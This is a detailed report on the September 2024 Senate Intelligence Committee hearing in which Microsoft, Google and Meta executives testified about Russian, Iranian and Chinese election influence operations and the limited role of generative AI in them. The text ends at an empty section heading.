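# The Senate Intelligence Committee hearing of September 18, 2024 on foreign election threats and AI

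## How the hearing came about

On September 18, 2024, 48 days before the US presidential election, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence questioned executives of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta about foreign attempts to influence the vote. The committee oversees the American intelligence agencies and does most of its work in private, but this session was public. It began at 2:35 p.m. in room SH-216 of the Hart Senate Office Building and lasted two hours. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired it, with Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, as vice chairman. The witnesses were Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft; Kent Walker, president of global affairs and chief legal officer of Alphabet, Google's parent company; and Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

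The hearing was about influence operations, which are covert efforts, here by foreign states, to shape what people in another country believe or how they vote. AI was only one part of that subject. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's official record, *Open Hearing* (2025), Walker testified that Google had "not yet seen AI bring about a sea change" in such attacks. Clegg said that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, had not so far made it harder for Meta to disrupt them. Warner acknowledged that the British and French elections that summer had passed without the massive AI interference he might have expected, but he thought the real effort would come closer to the American vote.

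### The inquiry into 2016

Warner presented the hearing as a check on work left unfinished since the committee's bipartisan investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. In 2017, in response to the committee's inquiries, Facebook shared the first evidence of the Russian operation. Russian operators had used tens of thousands of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter, Reddit, LinkedIn and several smaller sites to pose as American political, social and religious groups. Warner put the cost in the millions of dollars and the number of impressions (times a post was displayed on a screen) in the hundreds of millions. People made up the personas and ran the accounts; the generative AI tools of 2024 did not yet exist. Clegg testified that since 2017 Meta had removed more than 200 networks engaged in "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for networks of accounts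 that mislead people about who runs them.

Members of the committee still disagree about how much the 2016 operation mattered. Warner recalled that Russian imitations of the Tennessee Republican Party and of a Black Lives Matter site had drawn larger audiences than the real ones, and that Russia had tried to provoke violence between a pro-Muslim group and Texas separatists. Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, drew a different lesson from the committee's own report of more than 1,000 pages. He said Twitter users alone had produced more election content in about three hours than all the Russian agents together. The two accounts are compatible, because a campaign can be tiny beside a platform's total traffic and still reach many people in the groups it targets. But audience figures don't show how many votes changed, and neither senator offered a measure of that.

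The investigation ended with recommendations, and Warner wanted to know what had been done about them. They called for government and companies to share more information about malicious foreign activity, and for platforms to tell users about that activity and say more about where content came from and whether it was authentic. They also called for companies to make it easier for academics and civil society groups to study the platforms, a recommendation that Warner thought had received too little attention. The committee heard from the companies in September, having heard from the government that spring, when Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, updated senators on foreign threats as director of national intelligence.

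### The Tech Accord and Warner's letters

By then the companies had also made promises of their own. At the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials, 20 of them announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections on February 16, 2024, as Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024) records. Others joined later, and the Munich Security Conference now lists 27 signatories, among them Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, the former Twitter. (Warner told the hearing that 27 companies had signed in Munich, which runs the launch and the later additions together.)

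The accord is voluntary. Its text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images of two kinds: those that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important figures, and those that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. Most of the first kind are what people usually call deepfakes, meaning audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing what they did not. The signatories committed themselves to eight steps through the end of 2024:

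1. Develop and use technology that identifies realistic AI-generated media or certifies where media came from.
2. Assess their own AI models for the risk that people will use them to make deceptive election content.
3. Try to detect such content on their platforms.
4. Try to deal with it appropriately, with regard for free expression and satire.
5. Share good practice with each other, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
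6. Tell the public how they handle it.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups and academics.
8. Support public education about the problem.

Much of the first commitment relies on content credentials, which are tamper-evident data attached to a file to record its origin under the C2PA industry standard. The text also mentions watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, which are signals embedded in the content itself. The signatories admitted that no combination of these methods could fully remove the risk.

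The accord's omissions matter a good deal for the operations of that autumn. Its definition excludes written text, so a fake news article would not count even if a chatbot had written all of it. A video of actors performing a false scene or interview, which requires no AI, would not count either. The signatories acknowledged that older kinds of manipulation could serve the same purpose, but none of the eight commitments deals with them. The accord also exempts models built for research or mainly for business customers. Its wording is soft throughout ("seeking to", "working toward"), and it sets no penalty for a company that does nothing.

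On May 14, Warner wrote to the signatories to press for specifics, asking nine questions and giving them ten days to answer. He asked, among other things, whether each company attached content credentials to media made with its products, whether its license terms required the same of other firms that built on them, how a victim of impersonation could report it, and whether the company would take part in a common database of content that broke the rules. The letter appears in full in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). Warner later spoke of letters to all 27 signatories, but his office named only 26 recipients in May, leaving out ZEFR.

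Sen. Mark Warner published the replies on August 7. Twenty companies had answered, including X and Adobe, but Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota had not. GitHub and LinkedIn appear on neither list, possibly because Microsoft, which owns both, answered for them. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024), he acknowledged that many of the companies had clear policies against misuse. He found far less information about the staff and money behind enforcement, few clear channels for reporting impersonation, and no robust, standardized way for companies to share what they detected. At the hearing he called the companies' efforts "uneven" and questioned their substance.

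### Why Warner was more worried than before

In his opening statement, Warner named four developments that had raised his concern. One was that adversaries had learned how cheap and effective influence operations are. Vladimir Putin could try to weaken American support for Ukraine by putting out false information. Iran had increased its efforts since the war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023, infiltrating American protests over Gaza and denigrating Donald Trump. China had concentrated on lower-level races in which a candidate opposed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Warner did not connect any of these efforts to AI. It is plausible that such operations are cheap, but his only evidence that they are effective was that foreign governments keep trying them.

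He also pointed to growing scale and sophistication, a point that did involve AI. Warner had at first expected deepfakes, but he was now more struck by fake Fox News and Washington Post pages, which he thought almost any voter would believe were real. When he displayed some of them, he acknowledged that they "may not be what we thought of as AI". Congress had passed no legislation on the subject. Alabama, Texas, Michigan, Florida and California had passed laws on election deepfakes, but The Record's *'Iran vs. Trump, and Russia vs. Harris'* (2024) quotes Warner doubting that any of them was strong enough to affect foreign actors.

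American opinion had also changed. In 2016 Russia had to create fake personas to spread wild stories. By 2024 so many Americans distrusted federal agencies, the police and the press that a foreign service could find people already saying what it wanted said, and amplify them. This kind of influence is also harder to control because the people being amplified are real Americans expressing their own views.

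Warner's last concern was that the people who detect such operations had been set back, partly by litigation. In the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, Republican-led states and several individuals sued to stop federal officials from pressing platforms over content. Warner told The Record that week that government and companies had lost about eight months of communication because of the case (*Sen. Mark Warner hopes 'a little bit of name-and-shame'*, 2024). The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of direct injury needed to sue. In *Senate Intel Hearing*, a list of suggested questions for the senators, Keesing, Neikrie and colleagues (2024) read the ruling as an endorsement of such contacts under the Constitution, but the Court did not go that far. Warner said contact had resumed by September, but officials and companies needed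 time to rebuild their working arrangements.

Outside research on election disinformation had shrunk before the hearing. Stanford's Internet Observatory had closed its work on the subject, and Harvard's Shorenstein Center had ended an important project. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, counted "only one or two" independent organizations still at work and blamed lawsuits and harassment. Meta had also shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow content on its platforms. The committee's own recommendations on sharing information and on outside research had both suffered setbacks since 2020.

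Warner said that Meta, Google and especially X had cut back their self-policing, and Keesing and colleagues cited layoffs on the teams responsible for it at Meta and Alphabet. Clegg replied that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, slightly more than before. That figure covers all safety work worldwide, so it does not show whether the teams monitoring election interference had shrunk.

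### The weeks before the hearing

On September 4, two weeks before the hearing, the Justice Department announced two actions against Russia. In one, prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channeling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which news organizations soon identified as Tenet Media. The company paid well-known right-wing commentators to make videos, and several said they had not known where the money came from. AI played no part in the scheme as prosecutors described it. The commentators were real people giving their own opinions. At the hearing, Warner referred to indictments of "the Canadians in Tennessee", meaning Tenet's founders, but the indictment charged only the two RT employees.

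On the same day, the Justice Department seized 32 internet domains used by Doppelganger, the Russian operation behind the counterfeit news pages. Warner complained that the Tenet case had received nearly all the press attention.

Alongside the charges, the Treasury sanctioned RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, and other senior staff on September 4. On September 13 the State Department sanctioned Rossiya Segodnya, RT's parent group, and accused RT of housing a unit with cyber capabilities and ties to Russian intelligence. Meta then banned Rossiya Segodnya, RT and related outlets from its platforms, which Clegg said happened within the 48 hours before the hearing. One reason he gave was an interview in which, he said, the group's editor-in-chief had boasted of "guerrilla projects" in American democracy. Warner said he hoped the committee's interest had helped bring about the ban. Clegg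 also described the banned group as the source of much of the counterfeit news activity, but US authorities had traced Doppelganger to other organizations, chiefly a Moscow firm called the Social Design Agency.

Microsoft followed on September 17 with a report on false Russian videos about Vice President Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, including a staged hit-and-run story. The report came from the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks state-backed influence operations and published five reports on the 2024 election. In MTAC's naming system, "Flood" marks an influence group, "Sandstorm" an Iranian group, and "Storm" with a number a group it has not yet fully identified. Its name for Doppelganger is Ruza Flood. Iranian hackers had also stolen documents from the Trump campaign that summer and offered them to journalists. This was an attempted hack-and-leak, in which private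 material is stolen and passed to the press or public to damage its owner. The hackers got in by phishing (sending deceptive emails), and public accounts of the theft do not mention AI.

The Justice Department's revelations shaped the hearing, and The Record reported that they had prompted it, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. X's intended witness left the company on September 6, so the committee must have chosen him before the revelations or within two days of them. Warner gave The Record a broader motive, the companies' cutbacks, and said he hoped "a little bit of name-and-shame" would make them do better.

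### Who did not come

That witness was Nick Pickles, X's head of global affairs. NBC Philadelphia's *Elon Musk's X 'declined to send an appropriate witness' to Senate hearing* reported that a spokesperson for X attributed the absence to Pickles's resignation, while Warner's office said the company had declined to send a replacement. Both statements can be true, but the resignation explains only Pickles's absence, and X had twelve days to find a substitute. Warner especially regretted the absence because Twitter had cooperated closely with the committee's earlier investigations before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. TikTok was also absent, but a spokesperson told the Reuters reporter Paul that the committee had not invited it.

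Adobe's absence is harder to explain. The company makes Photoshop and helped found the C2PA standard, so it could have spoken with some authority about content credentials. Singh (2024) reported in *Tech firm executives to testify before US Senate about election threats* that Warner's office confirmed on September 11 that an Adobe representative would testify, and Keesing and colleagues still had questions ready for the company on September 16. The *Written Statement for the Record* (2024) from the advocacy group Issue One, dated the day of the hearing, refers to four companies, but only three came. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, said that "several more" invited companies had declined, but he did not name them. Neither Adobe nor the committee appears to have given a public reason for the change.

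## What Microsoft reported about Russia, Iran and China

Microsoft's Brad Smith told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the race between Trump and Harris had "also become an election of Iran versus Trump and Russia versus Harris". He was right about whom each government wanted to lose. *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued on behalf of the US intelligence agencies, also reports that Russia preferred Trump and Iran preferred Harris.

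The line simplifies the evidence, though. In his written testimony, *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries* (2024), Smith said that Iran had targeted candidates of both parties while leaning against Trump. China, which the line omits, had gathered intelligence and stoked discord without showing a clear preference. A month earlier, the US government had accused Iran of cyber operations against both presidential campaigns, according to The Algemeiner's *US Says Iran Cyber Operations Targeted Trump, Harris Campaigns*. Most of the detail comes from three MTAC reports, dated August 9, September 17 and October 23.

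### Russia

Microsoft's August 2024 MTAC report, *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, rated Storm-1516 the most effective of the Russian groups trying to influence the election. The group had concentrated on Ukraine until late April. It specializes in staged videos of performers posing as whistleblowers, witnesses or journalists. It publishes the story on a fake news site, and sympathetic accounts then spread it.

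The false hit-and-run story about Harris followed that method closely. On September 2 a website claiming to belong to KBSF-TV, a San Francisco station that did not exist, published a five-minute video of a woman in a wheelchair. She said that in 2011, when she was 13, Harris had hit her with a car and driven away. Someone had set up the site on August 20, and it went offline two days after the story appeared, but by then X accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers were sharing the video and screenshots of the article.

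Without using secret information, reporters showed in CBS News' *Sham U.S. news site spreads false claims about Kamala Harris* that the story was false. San Francisco police could find no record of the incident. The reporters traced the video's photograph of the crash to a 2018 accident in Guam. Its chest X-ray was dated 2004 and had apparently come from a medical journal. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the woman's face and voice and found no evidence of AI. "You don't really need technology to lie," he said. MTAC attributed the video to Storm-1516 on September 17 in Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024).

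The group made several other videos in the same way, and Microsoft reported no AI in them. A video from May showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, and some foreign news outlets believed the footage was really Ukrainian. In one from late August, people posing as Harris supporters beat up a supposed Trump supporter. In another, from September 25, a fake park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. MTAC found the ranger video "clearly scripted and unconvincing", and thought the group's real skill was surrounding a sensational claim with apparent evidence. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), MTAC's last report before the vote, described the ranger video and noted that an RT correspondent had openly promoted the story.

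In an October 16 video, a man accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexually assaulting him when he was a student at the high school where Walz had taught. MTAC attributed the video to Storm-1516 with only moderate confidence. The video showed signs of manipulation, but researchers disagreed about what kind and how much, so it is unclear whether AI was used.

Storm-1679 imitates organizations that people already trust. It had concentrated on France and the Paris Olympics, with videos imitating news services and intelligence agencies, before turning to Harris in September. It also moved its distribution from Russian-language Telegram channels to X, where its videos got more engagement. It copied the branding of Fox News, the FBI and the technology magazine Wired, and one video showed a fake New York billboard with false claims about Harris's policies. The group had repeatedly used generative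 AI in its Olympics campaigns, but MTAC reported that this had little effect. MTAC described imitation in the Harris videos but did not mention generative AI.

Volga Flood, better known as Rybar, presents itself as an independent blog about the war in Ukraine, but Smith described it as a media company with dozens of employees and separate teams for video, illustration, mapping and foreign languages. In January and February 2024 it opened accounts on Telegram and X under the name "TEXASvsUSA", posing as local activists. The accounts posted inflammatory material about immigration, called for violence and offered to pay followers for content. They also posted a 30-second AI-generated video, "Hold the Line", that showed a horde of immigrant zombies at the southern border. MTAC counted Volga Flood among the leading Russian users of AI to produce more material than its staff could alone. In September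 it also posted two deceptively edited videos of Harris, which Microsoft did not attribute to AI.

In three consecutive presidential elections, MTAC had seen Russian groups start attacking the Democratic candidate together in the last 90 days, and it inferred that the top of the Kremlin had ordered them to. MTAC may be right, but the 2024 evidence is weak because Biden's withdrawal in July meant that all these groups needed a new target at the same time, whether or not they had orders.

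### Iran

Microsoft says an intelligence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) runs the hacking group Mint Sandstorm. In June 2024, the group broke into a former senior adviser's personal email account and used it to email a high-ranking official of a presidential campaign. The message contained what looked like a forwarded email with a link, which passed through a domain the hackers controlled before going to the address it displayed. Smith testified that Microsoft's software detected and blocked the message.

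Other attempts succeeded. On September 27 prosecutors unsealed charges against three IRGC employees, announced in the Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation*. According to the indictment, as reported in ABC News' *Iranian operatives charged in the US with hacking Donald Trump's presidential campaign*, the hackers began targeting the Trump campaign in May and got into the email accounts of campaign officials and other allies. In late June and early July they emailed excerpts of stolen material to people then working with Biden's campaign. US agencies disclosed this on the day of the hearing, in a statement reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues statement on Iran’s malicious cyber efforts to affect US elections*.

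Google also tracked the same group, which it calls APT42. The *Written Testimony of Kent Walker* (2024) describes the group's attempts in May and June to break into the personal email accounts of about a dozen people connected with Biden or Trump. The hackers gained access to the Gmail account of one target, a prominent political consultant. None of these disclosures mentions AI. The National (2024) reported that Iran's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement in the election.

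Another IRGC-linked group, Peach Sandstorm, got into an account at a county government in a swing state. Microsoft could not tell whether the breach was related to the election. The group was trying common passwords against many organizations at once, and the account had few permissions.

Iran's use of AI was clearest in a network of fake American news sites that Microsoft calls Storm-2035. MTAC's August report covered four, including Nio Thinker, which was aimed at liberals and called Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur", and Savannah Time, which claimed to be a conservative paper in Georgia. MTAC concluded from the sites' source code and oddities in the articles that the operators were probably using AI to reword stolen American articles and to write headlines and keywords. This hid the source of the text and helped the sites attract search traffic.

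A week later, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts the operation used to write articles for five sites and short comments in English and Spanish. Some of the accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives. They mixed politics with posts about fashion and beauty, and sometimes asked ChatGPT to rewrite comments by real users. Few people responded. In October, MTAC found that despite the exposure, each site was still publishing about eight articles a week, attacking both Democrats and Republicans.

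Iran evidently preferred Harris, but a good part of its propaganda aimed at wider anger and distrust. The two-sided content doesn't fit well with "Iran versus Trump", and neither does a mid-October campaign in which an Iranian-run persona, Bushnell's Men, urged Americans to boycott the election because both candidates supported Israel's military operations. Microsoft did not report AI in that campaign.

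### China

MTAC described two Chinese operations that worked differently. One of them, Storm-1852, ran accounts that posed as American voters. Most claimed to be conservatives supporting Trump, while a few used progressive slogans. They asked followers whether they agreed with a policy or a candidate, replied to comments and formed groups with like-minded users. Smith suggested that the questions might be reconnaissance to learn how Americans think about divisive issues.

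The accounts also posted short videos cut from news footage, some of which drew hundreds of thousands of views. After the first attempt on Trump's life, they reposted claims that Democrats were involved and posted their own videos within about five hours. The videos were made with ordinary editing, and Microsoft did not attribute them to AI. In its August report, Microsoft mentioned one Chinese group using generative AI with "limited to no impact", but gave no example. Some of the accounts disappeared after reports of their activity.

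Taizi Flood, also called Spamouflage, is larger and clumsier. Microsoft links it to China's Ministry of Public Security. In the spring it used hundreds of accounts to inflame arguments over pro-Palestinian protests at American universities. From July, and more intensively from September, it turned on Republican politicians who had criticized China:

- Barry Moore, a House candidate in Alabama, whom it attacked for supporting Israel, often in antisemitic language.
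- Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, whom about two dozen accounts accused of corruption. Rubio was not up for reelection that year.
- Marsha Blackburn, a senator seeking reelection in Tennessee. By early October the accounts were also promoting her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson.
- Michael McCaul of Texas, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whom a handful of accounts accused of insider trading from mid-October.

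The Blackburn campaign got almost no response from real people, though some engaged with the posts about Moore. Microsoft did not report any use of AI in the four campaigns. Their targets match US officials' account, reported by The Record in early September, that China was staying out of the presidential race and concentrating on lower contests. Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, had raised concerns at the hearing that local candidates and officials get far fewer warnings than presidential campaigns do.

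Smith also disclosed a July cyberattack on an organization that supported the election. Microsoft attributed the attack to a state-affiliated group in China. Smith did not name the organization or mention AI.

### A deepfake and the staged videos compared

Smith gave the senators one new example of AI use. He said that "just this morning" a Russian group had put online an AI-enhanced video of Harris at a rally, saying words she never spoke. This was almost certainly the deepfake in MTAC's October report, in which an AI-generated voice has Harris say that Trump refused to "even die with dignity". The ID number of the X post that MTAC cites encodes the time of posting, which was 6:39 a.m. in Washington on the day of the hearing.

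Microsoft's audience figures for the Russian videos are as follows:

| Video | Use of AI | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|
| Trump effigy (May) | None reported | Several million impressions |
| Attack on a Trump supporter (August) | None reported | At least 5 million impressions |
| Harris hit-and-run (September) | None found | More than 2 million views of the original in a week |
| Fake billboard about Harris (September) | None reported | More than 100,000 views on X in four hours |
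| Harris deepfake (September) | AI-generated voice | Tens of thousands of views on X |
| Accusation against Walz (October) | Unclear | Nearly 5 million views on X in under a day |

The hit-and-run video had at least 20 times as many views as the deepfake, even if the deepfake reached 100,000, the top of the range. MTAC concluded that older techniques had much more "impact and reach" than AI.

That is a fair description of the reach of these cases, but it doesn't show that using AI held the deepfake back. Storm-1516 backed the hit-and-run story with a fake station and false evidence, and accounts with large followings shared it. The deepfake began on Russian-language accounts and got most of its known audience only after an RT correspondent shared it on September 23. With the same help, it might have reached many more people.

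The view counts are also rough. For the hit-and-run story, CBS News counted more than 7 million views across X posts that featured the article or video, while Smith's figure of 2 million covered only the original video. One person can account for several views, some viewers live outside the United States, and automated accounts can inflate the total.

View counts don't measure whether the video changed anyone's beliefs. Fortune (2024) reported that users began pointing out flaws in the hit-and-run story as soon as the video appeared. The count included skeptics who watched it, as well as people who already disliked Harris and were not going to vote for her. Measuring persuasion would require comparing the beliefs or votes of people who saw the video with those of similar people who did not, and Microsoft reported no such test. OpenAI did rate Storm-2035 near the bottom of level two on the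 Breakout Scale, a six-level scale from the Brookings Institution for the impact of influence operations. But that rating is based on how far material spreads across platforms and whether real people pick it up, so it doesn't measure persuasion either.

### What the others found about AI

In his written testimony, Smith called AI "less impactful than many had feared" in the year's elections so far, and Walker and Clegg gave the committee similar assessments. All three men worked for companies that sell or promote AI, so they had some interest in that conclusion, but their evidence came mostly from operations their companies had disrupted.

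In 2024 Google removed more than 11,000 YouTube channels connected to Russian influence operations and more than 22,000 connected to Chinese ones. Most output from its main Chinese example, the network Microsoft calls Taizi Flood, was low-quality material with no political message, and Walker said the Chinese operations were not gaining significant traction, so the higher total does not mean China was twice the threat. The totals have little to do with AI, and they cover influence operations generally, not just those aimed at American voters. Google had also seen foreign governments experiment with AI to produce fake websites, misleading articles and automated posts more efficiently.

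The *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (2024) describes a more specific case from Meta. A Russian campaign filled fictitious news sites with summaries of real articles, probably written by AI, and invented journalists with AI-generated profile photographs. Clegg did not say which country the campaign targeted. Meta could still find such networks because it looked for fake accounts acting together, which it can detect however well the articles are written. Meta also blocked a small Iranian effort on WhatsApp that targeted political and diplomatic officials, but did not report any use of AI in it.

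Five days after the hearing, the intelligence agencies judged in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. An ODNI official called it "an accelerant rather than a revolutionary tool", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Russia using AI ‘quickly and convincingly’ to interfere with US election*.

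Russia had produced the most AI content about the election of the three countries, in text, images, audio and video, though not all of it had spread widely. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish, much as Microsoft and OpenAI had found. Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies had not seen China use AI in operations aimed at particular election results.

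ODNI also said that for the danger to grow, foreign actors would have to get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without detection, build sophisticated models of their own, and get the results in front of the right people. Better fakes alone would not be enough. Storm-2035, for example, had plenty of AI-written text but almost no readers.

### How far outsiders can check

Outsiders can check much of what Microsoft said about the content, but far less of what it said about who was behind it. The reports include screenshots and links to some posts. Anyone could establish that KBSF-TV did not exist, and OpenAI published the addresses of the five Iranian sites. Linking a false video to a particular Russian group depends on evidence that MTAC mostly did not publish. Some of that evidence is probably available only to Microsoft. For example, Microsoft disclosed in *Russian election interference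 efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* that it had suspended more than 20 Microsoft email accounts created by ANO Dialog, a Russian state organization.

The companies admitted limits to what they could detect. When Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked whether they could tell that something came from abroad, Smith answered "not always, but often, yes". When Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked whether Google was mostly on top of the problem or could not know how much it was missing, Walker said it was the latter.

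US government disclosures corroborate some of Microsoft's findings. ODNI confirmed on September 23 that Russian influence actors had staged the hit-and-run video, though it did not name Storm-1516. The State Department, in offering rewards for information about people behind Rybar, referred to the TEXASvsUSA accounts that MTAC had reported in August. The Justice Department's September disclosures confirmed ANO Dialog's part in Doppelganger, and its indictment supported the attribution of the Trump campaign hack to the IRGC. Companies corroborated the findings on Storm-2035. OpenAI found the operation's ChatGPT accounts, and Meta confirmed that a related Instagram account was connected to Iran, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024).

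The Walz case took longer. The agencies concluded in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) that Russian actors had made and spread false claims of illegal conduct by Walz earlier in his career. In December the Treasury Department sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization working for Russian military intelligence, over deepfakes and election disinformation. The Treasury said the center had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate but, as MeriTalk noted, did not identify the candidate or the video. It was probably the Walz video, so the Treasury's account supports the attribution to Russia, but it does not establish whether AI altered the footage.

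These confirmations are not fully independent. OpenAI started from Microsoft's findings, and Google had referred the Iranian hacking to law enforcement in July. Their agreement still adds some support, because OpenAI had its own account records and prosecutors had to set out a criminal case. The claims about Chinese campaigns against Moore, Rubio, Blackburn and McCaul have the least support. Google tracked the same network and confirmed its links to China, but Microsoft cited no government confirmation of the attacks on those four politicians.

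## What the senators demanded and how the companies answered

The senators spent most of the hearing on what the companies should do about such operations. The Record reported that the companies "had few answers" and cited their limited view of the threat and the First Amendment. That is a little harsh, since the witnesses readily explained their policies, though they gave Warner almost none of the figures he wanted.

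### The counterfeit news pages

Warner and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, both displayed Doppelganger's counterfeit Fox News and Washington Post pages. *Doppelganger* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, quotes an FBI affidavit that calls the Post page a "nearly identical duplication" of the real site. The forgers copied the layout and, as Warner pointed out, the advertisements, and they put real reporters' names on false articles. Only the web address, which ended in ".pm" instead of ".com", showed that the page was fake. Kelly thought people would miss the difference unless they were looking for it.

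Doppelganger had worked this way for at least two years. Clegg told the committee that Meta had identified it first, but *Senate Intelligence Committee Chairman Presses Domain Registrars Providing Support to Russian Influence* (2024), from Senator Mark Warner's office, credits EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit research group, with identifying it in September 2022. Much of the material was about Ukraine. The Record quotes Meta's description of one fake Post article, based on a faked video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to admit he was a CIA puppet. The plans the Justice Department released in September 2024 also dealt with the American election and singled out swing states, including Ossoff's Georgia. Warner said the operation had also targeted Jewish Americans and Latinos.

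AI played a smaller part in the pages than some of the testimony suggested. Clegg spoke of "AI stories resembling real media", and Warner of "kind of AI techniques", but copying a website's design doesn't require AI. The Justice Department listed AI-generated content among Doppelganger's methods and said AI tools had helped make some of the paid ads that led people to the sites. Nobody at the hearing offered evidence that AI had written the articles on display.

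The 32 domains that the government seized included invented outlets such as waronfakes.com as well as imitations such as fox-news.in, according to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name business. A US court ordered eight companies that sell or manage domain names to redirect the addresses to FBI servers. Such seizures cut off the addresses, but the operators can buy new ones. Doppelganger had already used second addresses for its fake Post and Fox News sites.

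Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, asked whether the companies removed such pages once they knew about them. Smith said yes, and that the decision was not political because the pages misused other companies' trademarks. Rubio also thought they should be removed. Kelly then asked Walker whether a Google search could still lead to them. Walker had not checked, but he described tools that show when an image first appeared online and said that Google removed trademark-infringing material when it received complaints. Warner thought that the companies generally protected trademarks well and should have done the same for Fox and the Post, though he added that the two news organizations should be pressing for this themselves.

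Watermarks and content credentials do little against this kind of forgery, as Clegg conceded when Warner raised them, because forgers leave them out. Publishers can instead mark their genuine material, as the Republican National Convention did for more than 4,000 images with Microsoft's help. But readers will be suspicious of unmarked material only if they have learned to expect a mark.

Clegg preferred to target the networks of fake accounts that spread the links, which he called "the only foolproof way" to deal with the problem. Meta had blocked around 5,000 Doppelganger accounts and pages in three months of 2024. In his written testimony, Clegg said the company had also published more than 6,000 technical indicators that others could use to find the operation. Doppelganger continued despite these substantial efforts, which is evidence that the approach is not foolproof.

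The businesses that sell web addresses had no witness at the hearing. On October 24 Warner wrote to six of them, including GoDaddy, Namecheap and Verisign. According to Warner's office, Doppelganger's buyers had paid in cryptocurrency, hidden behind anonymizing services, used fictitious identities and, at least once, given a Russian address. Warner argued that this should have alerted the sellers, and said that Congress might have to legislate. Checking a buyer's identity doesn't require a seller to judge what any page says, so it avoids most of the free speech problems that took up so much of the hearing.

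### Warner's requests for data

Warner wanted to tell voters before the election how far the false material had spread. He asked the companies for:

- the number of Americans who had seen the counterfeit pages and the other Russian material in the Justice Department's documents;
- the number and content of the Russian advertisements that had got past the companies' checks, and who had bought them;
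- details of each company's "surge capacity" around the election, including the 48 hours after the polls closed.

He hoped for preliminary answers by the middle of the following week. Facebook had disclosed audience figures before. Fortune's *Here's How Many People Saw Russian-Backed Election Posts on Instagram* (2017) reported the company's disclosure that about 20 million Americans might have seen such posts there, but this came almost a year after the 2016 vote, too late to warn anyone. Even a full reply would have missed part of the audience, because platforms can count how often they displayed a link to a fake page and how often people clicked on it, but not everyone who reached the page by another route.

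Walker said he was happy to provide the data. All three companies later answered written questions, and the committee printed their replies at the back of the hearing record (Microsoft's start on page 71, Google's on page 85 and Meta's on page 116). Warner wrote to the domain companies five weeks after the hearing, but his office's announcement included no audience figure for the counterfeit pages.

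The prepared testimony partly answered the request about surge capacity. Smith wrote that Microsoft was setting up an election situation room that would be in constant contact with other companies' situation rooms. Meta would accept no new political advertisements in the final week and prohibited any that claimed victory early. Neither company stated in its testimony how many people would be on duty after the polls closed.

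The exchange about advertisements was sharper. Walker said Google's review of 2016 had found less than $4,000 of Russian spending. (In 2017, Google had put the figure at about $4,700.) Warner interrupted him to say that the Treasury had found, as recently as January, that Google and Meta repeatedly let Russian influence actors, including some under sanctions, use their advertising tools. Walker replied by citing YouTube's roughly 11,000 removals of content posted by Russian-linked entities, which did not answer the question about advertising.

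The available evidence supports only part of Warner's claim. In a letter to the Treasury, which Vote Smart reproduces, Warner cited reports that Ilan Shor, an oligarch under US sanctions, had continued to use Facebook advertising to influence elections in Moldova. Warner's staff had first asked the Treasury about this in February 2023. This example does not involve Google or American voters. The Justice Department's finding that Doppelganger used paid social media advertisements is better evidence for the United States, but it does not establish how many advertisements got through or who saw them.

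Meta required political advertisers to go through an authorization process, disclose who was paying, and say when they had used AI to make a realistic but false scene. It kept the advertisements in a public library for seven years. These rules work well when advertisers are willing to identify themselves, but Doppelganger was not.

### The last 48 hours

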